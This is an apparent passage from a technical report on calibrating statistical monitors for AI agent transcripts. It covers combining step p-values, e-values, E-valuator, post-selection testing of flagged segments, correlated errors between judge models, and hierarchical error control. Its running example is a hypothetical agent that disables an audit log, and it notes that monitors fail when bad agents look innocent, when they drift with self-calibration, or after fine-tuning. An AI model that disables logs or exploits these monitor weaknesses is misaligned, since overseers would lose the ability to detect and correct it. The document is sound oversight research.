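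### Building a parent's p-value from its children's

A monitor can also compute a chunk's p-value from the p-values of its steps instead of scoring the chunk separately. *Testing hypotheses on a tree* (Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) works up from the bottom of the tree in this way. This method needs no calibration set for chunks or transcripts. But the monitor has to score all 64 steps before it can judge the transcript, so zooming in no longer reduces the number of steps it scores.

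There are three common rules for combining the p-values of m children. Sort them so that p₍₁₎ is the smallest and p₍ₘ₎ the largest.

- Bonferroni: m × p₍₁₎.
- Simes: the smallest of the values m × p₍ⱼ₎/j, for j from 1 to m.
- Fisher: add up the logarithms of all m p-values, multiply by −2, and look up the result in a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom.

The rules detect different kinds of evidence, as two chunks of eight steps illustrate. In chunk A, one step has a p-value of 0.002 and the rest are unremarkable (0.15, 0.3, 0.45, 0.55, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95). In chunk B, three steps are mildly suspicious (0.03, 0.04 and 0.045) and the others have p-values of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The last column of the table gives the false alarm rate of a 5% test on a clean chunk whose eight p-values are always identical, which is the most extreme form of positive dependence.

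| Rule | Chunk A | Chunk B | False alarm rate with identical p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.016 | 0.24 | 0.6% |
| Simes | 0.016 | 0.12 | 5% |
| Fisher | 0.12 | 0.038 | 19% |

At the 5% level, Bonferroni and Simes flag only chunk A, and Fisher flags only chunk B. Chunk A is the more typical case for a monitor looking for a single bad step.

Simes's rule uses the same thresholds as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, so a chunk's Simes p-value is at or below q exactly when that procedure, run on the chunk's steps at level q, would flag at least one step. The Simes p-value is never larger than the Bonferroni value. But a low Simes p-value shows only that something in the chunk is bad, and Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, warn against using it to single out individual hypotheses.

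Bonferroni keeps the false alarm rate within its limit under any dependence between the steps. Simes is exact for independent, continuous p-values, but its false alarm rate can exceed the limit when the p-values are dependent. In the worst case the rate is multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which for eight steps would turn 5% into 13.6%. Benjamini and Yekutieli call the distribution that produces this worst case "quite bizarre". In the more realistic case of two negatively correlated normal test statistics, the rate exceeds its limit only very slightly.

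Fisher's test assumes independent p-values, and sharing a calibration set is enough to make them dependent. Bates and colleagues show that with three times as many test items as calibration items, Fisher's test at a nominal 5% has a false alarm rate of 20.5%. For eight steps and 199 calibration items, the same formula gives a rate of only about 5.3%. Judging by the 19% in the table, the steps' shared context is a much bigger problem. Simes is probably the best default here, and Fisher is hard to justify within a single transcript.

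### Positive dependence

Simes's rule is safe if the p-values satisfy a condition that Benjamini and Yekutieli named PRDS, for positive regression dependency on each one from a subset. The subset is the clean items. Call a collection D of possible results increasing if raising any of the p-values can never take a result out of D. "Every p-value in the chunk is above 0.2" is an example. The p-values are PRDS if, for every clean item i and every increasing D, the probability

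P(the p-values fall in D, given that pᵢ = x)

never goes down as x goes up. In other words, learning that a clean step has a higher p-value never makes high p-values elsewhere less likely. Benjamini and Yekutieli prove that under PRDS the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still keeps the FDR at or below q times the clean fraction, just as it does under independence.

If the test statistics are normally distributed, PRDS holds when no clean item's statistic is negatively correlated with any other item's.

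Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values that share a calibration set are also PRDS, provided the clean test items are independent of each other and of the calibration data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the intuition that if the calibration set happens to have unusually low scores, every new item looks more suspicious at once. With n calibration items, the correlation between the p-values of two clean items is only 1/(n + 2), or about 0.005 when n is 199. The proof by Bates and colleagues applies to a single held-out calibration set. According to *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024), it is unclear whether the same dependence holds when the calibration scores come from overlapping subsets of the data, as in cross-validation.

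The result of Bates and colleagues applies to a batch of unrelated transcripts, but not to the 64 steps of one transcript, because those aren't independent. The steps' p-values probably rise and fall together, since a vague request or a production server makes every step look more suspicious. This general tendency is weaker than PRDS. PRDS would hold if the scores were normal with such a shared component, but real scores aren't normal.

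The way the company prompts the monitor can also make the scores negatively dependent. If the company gives the monitor eight steps at once and has it pick out the most suspicious, a high score for one step tends to lower the others. Scoring each step in a separate call removes this source of dependence.

### E-values and Ville's inequality

An ordinary p-value is meant for a test run at a point fixed in advance. A monitor following an agent needs to check the evidence after every step and stop once the evidence is strong enough, which e-values allow.

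An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the thing tested is clean. It can then reach 20 at most 5% of the time, or its average would be above 1. In general, it reaches 1/α with probability at most α, so flagging at 1/α gives a false alarm rate of at most α. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, even if they depend on each other, so a chunk's e-value can be the average over its eight steps. Averaging dilutes the evidence from a single bad step, much as a Bonferroni correction does. If the other seven e-values are near zero, the bad step needs an e-value of about 160 to bring the average to 20.

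For repeated looks, the e-values must start at 1, and on a clean transcript the expected next value, given everything so far, must never be above the current one. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a sequence *ever* reaches 1/α on a clean transcript is at most α, however long the transcript is. For example, a gambler who starts with £1, plays a fair game and can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever holding £20.

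Suppose clean steps get a high score 5% of the time and steps in bad transcripts get one 20% of the time, independently of each other. The monitor keeps a running product that starts at 1. It multiplies this product by 20/5 = 4 after each high score and by 80/95 ≈ 0.84 after any other score. On a clean transcript, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × (80/95) = 1. Three high scores at the start bring the product to 64, which is above 20.

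This is a poor way to find a single bad step late in a transcript. After 42 ordinary steps the total has shrunk to about 0.0007, and it would take eight high scores in a row, starting at step 43, to raise it above 20. The multipliers are based on the assumption that bad transcripts look somewhat worse throughout, so a long stretch of ordinary steps counts as strong evidence that the transcript is fine.

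### E-valuator and the maximum over a transcript

E-valuator, which Sadhuka and colleagues released in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, builds on this idea. It uses the scores from any verifier to determine after each step whether to reject the run. Its null hypothesis is that the run will end in a correct answer. A run can end in a correct answer and still be harmful, so using E-valuator for safety monitoring would require calibrating it on clean transcripts instead of successful ones.

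The statistic after step t is a density ratio: how likely the scores so far would be in a failing run, divided by how likely they would be in a successful one. By Bayes' rule this equals

Mₜ = [P(fail | scores so far) / P(succeed | scores so far)] × [P(succeed) / P(fail)].

The second form is useful because a simple classifier can estimate it. Sadhuka and colleagues train one logistic regression for each step number on half of the calibration data. If 90% of runs succeed and the classifier gives the current run a 40% chance of failing, then M = (0.4/0.6) × (0.9/0.1) = 6.

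With the true densities, M would satisfy Ville's inequality, and its logarithm would grow faster on average in failing runs than that of any competing sequence of e-values. With estimated densities, Ville's inequality is no longer guaranteed to hold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that relied on Ville's threshold. On one of two models, its false alarm rate exceeded the limit whether that was set at 5% or 10%.

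So E-valuator sets its threshold from data. For each successful run in the other half of the calibration set, it records the highest value that M reached at any step. A run triggers an alarm exactly when its maximum exceeds the threshold, so the threshold should be a value that at most a fraction α of successful runs ever exceed. To be safe, the method sorts the n maxima from lowest to highest and uses the k-th, where k is the smallest number with

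P(Binomial(n, 1 − α) ≥ k) ≤ δ.

The k-th maximum is too low only if at least k of the n maxima lie below the true cutoff. Each maximum does so with probability at most 1 − α, so the binomial formula bounds the chance that at least k do by δ. The false alarm rate on successful runs is therefore at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data.

If n is too small, no k satisfies the condition and the method never raises an alarm. The most cautious choice is k = n, which requires (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, or

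n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

This comes to 299 clean transcripts for α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, and 59 for α = δ = 0.05. With 299, the threshold is the highest of the maxima, and the false alarm rate averages at most 1 in 300 across calibration sets. A plain conformal test needs only 99 transcripts for an average rate of 1%. The other 200 are needed to be 95% sure that the rate is at most 1% with the one calibration set in use.

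Taking the maximum reduces each transcript to a single number, so the company doesn't have to correct for the number of steps or account for how the scores within a transcript depend on each other. This works for any score, including a suspicion score out of 10. But the guarantee covers only clean transcripts, which makes it weak control. And since Mₜ depends on all the scores up to step t, an alarm at step 50 may well be due to step 43.

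Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six datasets: three of mathematics problems (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and three of question answering (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). It kept the false alarm rate within the limit on all six, and no other method that did so detected more failures. These are the results on HotpotQA with a limit of 40%:

| Method | False alarms | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|
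| Verifier's own probabilities | 60% | 84% |
| Density ratio with a randomised Ville threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's scores with a threshold on the maximum | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

A limit of 40% is far too loose for a company that reads 50 transcripts a week. The verifiers in these tests were also weak, ranking a successful run above a failing one only 59% to 70% of the time. Stopping doubtful runs early still saved some computation. On MATH, E-valuator used 84% of the tokens, while accuracy fell from 57% to 49%.

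Schirmer and colleagues are less convinced that the density ratio is worth using. They set a single threshold on the verifier's raw score, also with a statistical guarantee, and found that it detected failures about as well as E-valuator, and sooner. Sadhuka and colleagues had found the opposite on both counts. The results may differ because the two groups used different verifiers, and the density ratio has less to add when the raw score is already good. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests on harmful text, the monitors caught nearly everything with a verifier trained for that task, but less than 80% with a general-purpose verifier on another dataset.

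Each method can limit either false alarms or misses, but not both at the same time. To limit misses, a company would need to calibrate on dozens or hundreds of real bad transcripts, which most companies presumably don't have.

### What breaks calibration

All of these guarantees require that new clean transcripts resemble the calibration set. Three things commonly go wrong.

The first is that some calibration items labelled clean are actually bad. This usually makes the monitor too cautious, because the bad items have high scores and raise the p-values of the steps being tested. If two of the five supposedly clean steps that scored at least 8 were really bad, step 43's p-value should have been 4/198, or 0.02, instead of 0.03. When the threshold is very small, a single mislabelled item can prevent detection. With 1,279 calibration steps and one of them mislabelled, a step can meet the Bonferroni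 threshold only if it scores higher than the mislabelled one.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) measured the effect of mislabelled calibration items on six image datasets. With a 1% target and 3% of the calibration items mislabelled, the actual false alarm rate was 0.5%, and calibrating on a perfectly clean set would have detected about 55% more outliers. The false alarm rate can instead exceed the target if the bad items score lower than clean ones, as they might if an agent is good at looking innocent.

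Deleting the most suspicious calibration items does more harm than the original problem. In the same experiment, it raised the false alarm rate to 2.7% because it also removed clean items that merely looked bad. A company makes this mistake when it treats every transcript its monitor didn't flag as clean. Having people check the 50 highest-scoring items and remove only the ones that were really bad brought the false alarm rate back to 1% and recovered nearly all the lost detections. Using the same 50 labels for a small random calibration set produced no detections, because the lowest p-value such a set can give is about 0.02.

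A change in tasks is more dangerous because it can raise the false alarm rate without any sign in the calibration data. Gao set thresholds for at most 10% false alarms, but on new user tasks in the same benchmark the actual rates were 18.7% to 20%. If the new tasks had resembled the old ones, the classifier with the 18.7% rate would have had about a 0.2% chance of doing that badly. Calibrating each kind of task separately helps with known differences, such as development and production servers, but every category then needs its own clean transcripts. On another benchmark, Gao had 23 independent clean cases, too few to set even a 10% threshold.

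The agent can change too. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) kept activation-reading monitors fixed while updating the models they monitored. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, mostly did no harm. Fine-tuning (further training) often made the monitors unreliable, especially those that looked for private information. Duan recommends rechecking monitors after every fine-tuning. A monitor that reads only text doesn't depend on the model's internals, but its scores for clean steps will still shift if a new model writes longer explanations or runs more commands. A change to the monitor is easier to handle, because the company can run the new version on its existing labelled transcripts.

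Labelling 299 transcripts would take reviewers who read 50 a week about six weeks. The monitor could instead recalibrate itself on unlabelled traffic, raising its threshold when it flags too much and lowering it when it flags too little. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) explains that this adjustment compensates for any real fault that develops slowly, just as it does for harmless drift. If agents disabled a few more audit logs every week, the threshold would rise along with their scores, and the monitor would still flag 1% of transcripts.

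## Testing a segment after its transcript has been flagged

Even a perfectly calibrated p-value can mislead if the monitor flagged the transcript because of the segment being tested. Statisticians call this double dipping, which means using the same data to choose a question and to answer it. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) notes that statisticians have worried about this since at least the 1940s.

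### How a flag changes a p-value

Suppose a monitor divides each transcript into eight segments with independent p-values and flags the transcript if the lowest is at most 0.00126. It flags about 1% of clean transcripts, since 1 − (1 − 0.00126)⁸ ≈ 0.01. To find the bad segment in a flagged transcript, it tests all eight at the 5% level with a Bonferroni correction, which sets the threshold at 0.05/8 = 0.00625. Every flagged transcript already has a segment at or below 0.00126, so this second test always finds a significant segment, even when the transcript is clean. Of the 99,900 clean transcripts in the earlier base-rate example, the monitor would flag about 999 and wrongly identify at least one segment as bad in each.

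A low p-value for a segment is weaker evidence once the transcript has been flagged. Out of 100,000 clean transcripts, the monitor flags 1,000. Segment 6 has a p-value of 0.001 or less in 100 of the 100,000, and the monitor flags all of those. Segment 6 therefore has a p-value that low in 10% of the flagged clean transcripts. Its ordinary p-value of 0.001 becomes a conditional p-value of 0.1, meaning one that is valid given the flag.

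A segment has a conditional p-value of 0.00625 when its ordinary p-value is 0.0000625. With that threshold, the monitor would pick out a segment in about 50 of the 999 falsely flagged transcripts. But a conformal p-value can be that small only if the company has at least 15,999 clean calibration segments.

The correction is proportionally smaller for segments that didn't trigger the flag. It raises an ordinary p-value of 0.03 fivefold, to 0.15, but raises one of 0.001 a hundredfold, to 0.1.

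All of this assumes that the whole transcript is clean. If segment 6 is so bad that it always triggers the flag, the flag gives no information about the other seven segments, and their ordinary p-values remain valid. Neufeld and colleagues ran a simulation that picks the best-looking of several candidates and computes an ordinary 90% confidence interval for its true value. Fewer than 1% of the intervals contained the true value when there were no real effects, compared with 89% when the effects were strong. The selection effect is therefore worst when the evidence is weak or there is nothing to find, and in the base-rate example 92% of flagged transcripts were clean.

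The Bonferroni guarantee still holds in the eight-segment example, but it applies to all clean transcripts, and the monitor picks out a segment in only 1% of those. Reviewers see only the flagged ones. Neufeld and colleagues argue that a guarantee should hold for whatever the analyst ends up examining. In another of their simulations, one candidate was truly better than the rest. Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals for the apparent winner were right 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the apparent winner was the wrong candidate. They concede that a conditional guarantee can be so strict that almost nothing passes, in which case an unconditional one may be more realistic. (Some methods for trees of tests limit errors over all transcripts by adjusting the thresholds instead.)

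### Two conditional p-values and a hybrid

Geneticists face the same problem when they test a whole gene and then look for the variant responsible. Heller, Meir and Chatterjee (2017), in *Post-selection estimation and testing following aggregated association tests*, worked out conditional p-values for this case. Applied to transcripts, their method starts with one score per segment, scaled to follow a standard normal distribution when the segment is clean. An aggregate test combines the scores into one number. For eight independent segments this can be the sum of squares,

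S = z₁² + z₂² + … + z₈²,

and flagging when S exceeds 20.09 gives a false alarm rate of 1%. If the scores are correlated in a known way, the Wald test adjusts the sum accordingly. Squaring means that an unusually innocent score also counts as evidence, so a monitor would do better with a weighted sum of the scores, for which Heller and colleagues describe a similar correction.

Suppose the squares of the other seven scores add up to R. The monitor then flags the transcript exactly when z₆² is above 20.09 − R. With R = 7, which is the average for seven clean segments, z₆ has to be above 3.62 or below −3.62. So if segment 6 is clean, its score given the flag follows a truncated normal distribution, which is the normal curve with the middle cut out and the tails scaled up to a total probability of 1. With Z a standard normal variable, the conditional p-value is

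p = P(|Z| ≥ |z₆|) / P(|Z| ≥ √(20.09 − R)).

If R is above 20.09, the other segments would have triggered the flag by themselves, so the denominator is 1 and the ordinary p-value needs no correction.

The general form of this argument is the polyhedral lemma, from *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (2013). It separates correlated normal scores into the score under test and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it, and holds the remainder fixed. The selection event then restricts the tested score to a known range, leaving its true mean as the only unknown in its distribution. The lemma is named for selection rules that confine the data to a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, but the argument also works for the sum-of-squares rule, which has a curved boundary.

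The polyhedral p-value is valid for a clean segment regardless of which other segments are bad. But when a single bad segment triggers the flag, this p-value depends only on how far the score exceeds the minimum needed for the flag, which discards most of the evidence.

The other option is to calculate as if all eight segments were clean, as in the counting example that turned 0.001 into 0.1. This calculation lets the other segments' scores vary instead of fixing them at their observed values. Heller and colleagues call the result the global-null p-value. They prove that for normal scores and the Wald test, it remains valid even when other segments are bad. Bad segments elsewhere make a flag more likely whatever segment 6 contains, so the correction is larger than necessary, which is safe. For sums of squares with other weights, they show that the p-value remains valid only for large samples.

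Since nobody knows in advance how many segments are bad, Heller and colleagues also propose a hybrid, which takes the smaller of the two p-values and doubles it. The doubling corrects for having two chances to get a small p-value. The table compares these p-values for a segment in two flagged transcripts.

| | One bad segment | Several bad segments |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the segment under test | 4 | 3 |
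| Sum of the other seven squares | 7 | 26 |
| Ordinary p-value | 0.00006 | 0.0027 |
| Polyhedral p-value | 0.21 | 0.0027 |
| Global-null p-value | 0.006 | 0.07 |
| Hybrid p-value | 0.011 | 0.005 |

In the first transcript, only the global-null p-value for the segment is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00625. In the second, the polyhedral and hybrid p-values are below it, but the global-null p-value is not.

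Detection rates are easier to calculate for the earlier rule, which flags a transcript when its lowest p-value is at most 0.00126. If the segments are independent, both kinds of conditional p-value are also valid for that rule. The next table gives the chance that the monitor flags the transcript and then finds a particular bad segment at the 0.00625 threshold. When only one segment is bad, it scores four standard deviations above the clean average. When all eight segments are bad, each scores three standard deviations above it.

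| p-value used | One bad segment in eight | All eight bad |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84% | 69% |
| Polyhedral | 38% | 69% |
| Global-null | 57% | 20% |
| Hybrid | 50% | 60% |

The ordinary p-value detects the most, but it produces a false alarm in every clean transcript that the monitor flags. The global-null p-value is the best of the corrected versions for a monitor looking for one bad step.

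Heller and colleagues' simulations show the same pattern. They simulated groups of 50 genetic variants in 10,000 people and examined a group only if its aggregate p-value was at most 0.001. To measure power, they gave one, two, four or eight of the variants a real effect, at four signal strengths, and aimed for an FDR of 10%. The global-null and hybrid versions had the most power when few variants had real effects, and all the methods did about equally well when many did. The polyhedral version caught up with the others once the signal was strong enough and spread across enough variants.

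The FDR was also checked with either no real effects or three. With ordinary p-values, it exceeded the target in every setting. With corrected p-values, it stayed at or close to the target except when there were no real effects and the noise had heavier tails than a normal distribution. In that case, the global-null and hybrid versions exceeded the target, while the polyhedral version was more robust. This is a concern for monitors because clean steps that look terrible, such as legitimate mass deletions, give scores a heavy tail.

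In the gene ANGPTL4, the polyhedral correction changed the p-value of only one of 32 variants. In data on 3,549 people, the gene as a whole had a p-value of 0.000075 for association with blood fat levels, well below the selection threshold of 0.0125. The variant R278Q contributed most to the aggregate score, and the correction raised its p-value from 0.0023 to 0.0103. The p-values of the other 31 didn't change, because the gene would still have passed if any one of them had been left out. One of those, E40K, had a p-value of 0.0010, below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0016, and other studies have since confirmed its effect.

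### Fresh evidence

A company can avoid the correction if it flags transcripts with one body of evidence and tests their segments with another. Medical laboratories do something similar when they pool samples. *Post-selection Inference in Regression Models for Group Testing Data* (Shen, Gregory and Huang, 2025) describes how a laboratory mixes specimens from, say, two to ten people, tests the mixture, and retests each person individually if the result is positive. This resembles zooming in, except that each retest is a new assay with its own chance of error, while a monitor rereads the same text.

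Statisticians usually get fresh evidence by sample splitting, which means using one random half of the data to choose a question and the other half to answer it. This works for a drug trial because both halves of the patients respond to the same drug, but it works badly for a transcript with a single bad step. Suppose the monitor flags transcripts based on the odd-numbered steps and saves the even-numbered ones for later. If step 43 triggers the flag, no evidence about that step remains for the second test. Shen and colleagues also point out that the result can depend heavily on the random split.

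Asking the same model again doesn't provide an independent check either, even if its answers vary at random. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to each factual question that a language model got wrong. For some questions, all 15 repeated the same mistake. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but these fully consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. A method that looks for disagreement between samples rated inconsistent errors as more likely to be wrong than correct answers 82% to 92% of the time, but did so for consistent errors only 36% to 54% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. If a monitor misreads a routine deletion as sabotage because of something in the text, it will probably misread it again.

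A different model helps more, though studies disagree on how much. Tan and colleagues found that a larger model from another company consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that one model consistently got wrong. Studies of AI judges found more shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.56 between GPT, Claude and Grok models acting as judges, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, language models repeated 96% of the most confident errors of a different kind of model, compared with about 50% expected by chance. These results may differ because a factual question has many possible wrong answers, while a judge choosing between two options has only one. A monitor's verdict on a segment is more like the judge's choice.

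Judges can also share a bias towards accusation. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 51% of the items that all nine judges got wrong were ones they had mislabelled as contradictions, though only 16.5% of all items really were contradictions.

Even a weak correlation does a lot of damage when the first monitor rarely flags. If the first monitor flags a fraction a₁ of clean items, the second flags a fraction a₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then the second monitor's false alarm rate on what the first one flagged is

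a₂ + ρ × √(a₂(1 − a₂)(1 − a₁)/a₁).

With a₁ = 1% and a₂ = 5%, a correlation of 0.2 raises the second monitor's false alarm rate after a false alarm by the first from 5% to 48%. At a correlation of 0.07, the average Hossain and colleagues measured between frontier models and small open-weight ones, the rate is still 20%. Their figures come from judging pairs of answers and cover all kinds of error, so the correlation between two monitors' false alarms could well differ. But the second monitor's usual false alarm rate would apply only if its errors were almost completely independent of the first's.

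Hossain and colleagues' results also suggest that a weaker second monitor can be more independent than the strongest one. Adding five small open-weight judges to six frontier judges raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, even though the small judges were much less accurate. Two copies of a model trained with different random seeds still had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, so retraining the same monitor gains little.

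Evidence from outside the transcript, like Caper's sandbox reports, is probably better than any second reading. In the 64-step case, a script could check whether the deployment server's audit log is on. The script can fail too, but not because of how the agent worded its messages.

If the second test's errors are unrelated to the flag, its p-values are valid for every clean segment, including those in a partly bad transcript. However, the monitor loses power because it can't reuse the evidence behind the flag, so even a step that looked highly suspicious on the first reading must be detected by the second test alone.

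A company can also randomly split a single p-value into two. Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference after selection on randomized p-values*, take the square root of the p-value, then multiply that square root by a random number between 0 and 1 to get a second number. A coin flip decides which number to use for selection and which to save for the later test. If the original p-value is evenly spread between 0 and 1 when the segment is clean, the two new p-values are independent and both are valid.

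Splitting the p-value does not create extra evidence. With a 5% threshold at both stages, the segment passes both only if the square root of its original p-value is at most 0.05, so the original p-value must be at most 0.0025. An exact correction without randomness leads to the same threshold, and Perry and Witten prove that the two methods flag the same cases. By their formulas, a bad segment that scores three standard deviations above average passes both stages 58% of the time. Adding random noise to the score, a more common way of splitting, lowers this to 47%. A single 5% test of a segment chosen in advance would catch it 91% of the time.

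### Exact correction for a known rule

If the company knows how a segment's p-value affects whether the monitor goes on to test it, it can correct for the selection directly. Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, gives a general formula. Let s(x) be the probability that the monitor tests the segment if its p-value is x. Then

conditional p-value = ∫₀ᵖ s(x) dx / ∫₀¹ s(x) dx.

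The denominator is the chance that the monitor tests a clean segment, and the numerator is the chance that it does so with a p-value of p or less. If the monitor tests only steps with p-values up to 0.05, the formula gives p/0.05, so a p-value of 0.001 becomes 0.02. In the eight-segment example, s(x) depends on the other segments. If one of them is already at or below 0.00126, the monitor tests segment 6 whatever its p-value, and that p-value stays the same. Otherwise, the conditional p-value is p/0.00126. This reasoning is the same as in the polyhedral argument, but it does not use the normal distribution.

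The formula requires that a clean segment's p-value have a density that never falls as p rises. Sood shows that most standard tests meet this condition. Conformal p-values take only discrete values, so the company would first have to break ties at random. If the transcript is partly bad, each clean segment's p-value must also be valid given the other segments' results. The correction then works whatever those segments contain. Steps that share a vague request or a production server usually won't meet this second condition.

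Exact correction loses the most power when two findings are about equally strong. If the monitor reports only the segment with the lowest p-value, Sood's formula divides that p-value by the second lowest. For example, if an agent disabled two audit logs and the two segments have p-values of 0.00001 and 0.00002, the conditional p-value is 0.5. Bonferroni on eight segments would give 0.00008. The first segment can't be confirmed because the second is nearly as extreme, even though the evidence for both is strong.

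*On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) explains that conditional methods lose power because they discard the information used for selection and use only the rest. How much remains depends on how easily the segment passed. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014) compares conditioning with sample splitting for two measurements of the same quantity, where the analyst continues only if the first measurement is above 3. If the true value is far above 3, the first measurement would almost always pass, so nearly all of its information remains usable. Splitting discards it anyway, which makes the confidence interval about 41% longer than necessary. If the true value is far below 3, the first measurement adds almost no usable information, and the two methods do about equally well.

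For most AI monitors, the bigger obstacle is that nobody knows s(x). A language model that reads a whole transcript and returns a verdict doesn't compute that verdict from segment p-values. The correction therefore applies only to monitors that compute the transcript's verdict from segment scores, for instance with Simes's rule.

### False flags as the reference set

A company that doesn't know the selection rule can still apply it to transcripts with known labels and see which ones it selects. In *Conformalized Multiple Testing after Data-dependent Selection*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2024) run the selection procedure on the calibration data and compute conformal p-values using only the clean items that are selected. *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) applies the same idea to prediction intervals. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) calls the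 retained items the reference set and requires them to be exchangeable with the new item after accounting for the selection.

A monitor's reference set consists of clean transcripts that it falsely flagged. The company runs the segment test on each transcript and records the highest segment score. It then uses these maxima in place of the calibration scores in the conformal formula.

Suppose chunk 6 scores 9.2, and 7 of 199 falsely flagged transcripts contained a chunk that scored at least that high. Then p = (7 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.04, and the monitor can report chunk 6 at the 5% level. As with E-valuator, the test uses each transcript's highest chunk score, so it doesn't need to correct for the number of chunks tested. When the monitor flags a clean transcript, the chance that it then reports any chunk is at most 5%.

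This test needs far less data than the 15,999 calibration segments in the earlier example, since 19 false flags are enough for a p-value of 0.05. Reviewers also collect this data in their normal work, because every flagged transcript they find harmless can join the reference set. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate produces 199 false flags from about 20,000 clean transcripts, and reviewers who read 50 transcripts a week could check those flags in about four weeks. If they read only some of the flagged transcripts, they should choose them at random.

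Wang and colleagues prove that their p-values are valid if all items are drawn independently from the same source and the selection rule is stable, which roughly means that replacing one item doesn't change how the rule treats the others. A fixed monitor with a fixed threshold meets this condition. A rule that picks the 50 highest-scoring transcripts each week also meets it, provided the company applies that week's cutoff to the calibration transcripts too. The company needs a new reference set after any change to the monitor's prompt or threshold.

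When only part of a transcript is bad, the proof shows that the transcript isn't clean, but not that the reported chunk is the bad one. The global-null argument suggests that the test is still usually conservative. In a falsely flagged transcript, some clean chunk had to look bad enough to cause the flag. If chunk 6 caused the flag because it really is bad, the clean chunks around it should look less suspicious than that falsely flagged chunk. But if disabling the audit log in step 43 also makes the neighbouring chunks look suspicious, their scores could exceed anything in the reference set. A company could test for this by planting a known bad step in ordinary transcripts and checking how often the monitor reports one of the clean chunks.

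This method has nearly the same power as the global-null p-value, because the reference set estimates the same distribution from data. With enough false flags, it would find the single bad segment in the earlier table about 57% of the time, and each of eight moderately bad segments about 20% of the time. Unlike the global-null calculation, it requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed, so a heavy tail is not a problem.

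The company has too few false flags to test the steps inside chunk 6 at the 5% level. That test should use chunks that the monitor falsely reported, and a 5% test of chunks falsely reports one in at most 5% of falsely flagged transcripts. The 199 false flags would yield about ten such chunks, so the smallest p-value a step could get is 1/11, or 0.09. To reach 0.05, the company would need 19 falsely reported chunks, which takes about 380 false flags, or 38,000 clean transcripts.

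## Limiting the chance of even one false accusation

A search through one transcript can run 17 or more tests. A company may want to limit the chance that any of them flags something clean, which is the family-wise error rate (FWER) of the whole search. Adding branches to the search tree raises this rate, though adding levels doesn't necessarily.

### A path chosen in advance

Suppose a company always wants to know how its agents finish their work. Its monitor tests the whole transcript, then the last chunk, then step 64, and stops at the first node it doesn't flag. Because the company chose this path before the monitor produced any results, each of the three tests can run at 5% and the FWER is still at most 5%.

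This works because everything inside a clean node is also clean, so the clean nodes on the path are all at its lower end. The monitor can reach the lower clean nodes only by first flagging the topmost one. Any false alarm on the path therefore requires a false alarm on the topmost clean node, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The limit would be the same for a path with twenty levels. In the 64-step case, where only step 43 is bad, the topmost clean node on this path is chunk 8.

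*On Procedures Controlling the FDR for Testing Hierarchically Ordered Hypotheses* (Lynch and Guo, 2016) gives even looser thresholds for limiting the FDR on a fixed path. With m tests, the i-th can run at mα/(m − i + 1), so three tests at α = 5% can run at 5%, 7.5% and 15%. By the third test, the monitor has already raised two flags. If both were correct, a false third flag makes only a third of the flags false, so a 15% chance of a false third flag adds 5 percentage points to the FDR. This helps reviewers little, because a reviewer who opens the third step learns almost nothing from the correct flags above it.

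The protection disappears when the results determine the path. Suppose the monitor opens only the chunk with the lowest p-value and flags it if that p-value is 0.05 or less. If the disabled audit log looks harmless, the chosen chunk will usually be one of the seven clean ones. The lowest of seven independent clean p-values is 0.05 or less about 30% of the time.

Testing every child at 5% is worse. If the monitor correctly flags the transcript and chunk 6, it also tests seven clean chunks and the seven clean steps around step 43. If errors are independent, it has a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of flagging at least one of these 14 clean nodes.

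### Meinshausen's rule

The statistician Nicolai Meinshausen solved this problem in *Hierarchical testing of variable importance* (2008) by dividing the 5% among the branches according to their size. A node that covers |C| of the transcript's m steps has the threshold

α × |C|/m,

and the monitor tests it only if it has flagged every node above it. These are the thresholds for the 64-step case. The last column shows how many clean calibration items a conformal p-value needs to get that low.

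| Node | Steps covered | Threshold | Clean items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 64 | 0.05 | 19 transcripts |
| Chunk | 8 | 0.00625 | 159 chunks |
| Step | 1 | 0.00078 | 1,279 steps |

The proof extends the argument for a single path. Call a clean node topmost if no clean node contains it. To flag any clean node, the monitor must at some point flag a topmost one. Two topmost clean nodes never share a step, because overlapping nodes in a tree always lie one inside the other. Together they therefore cover at most m steps. The monitor flags each of them with probability at most α|C|/m, so

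FWER ≤ sum of α|C|/m over the topmost clean nodes ≤ α.

The 64-step case has 14 topmost clean nodes (seven chunks and seven steps). They cover 63 steps, so the FWER is at most 63/64 of 5%, or 4.9%.

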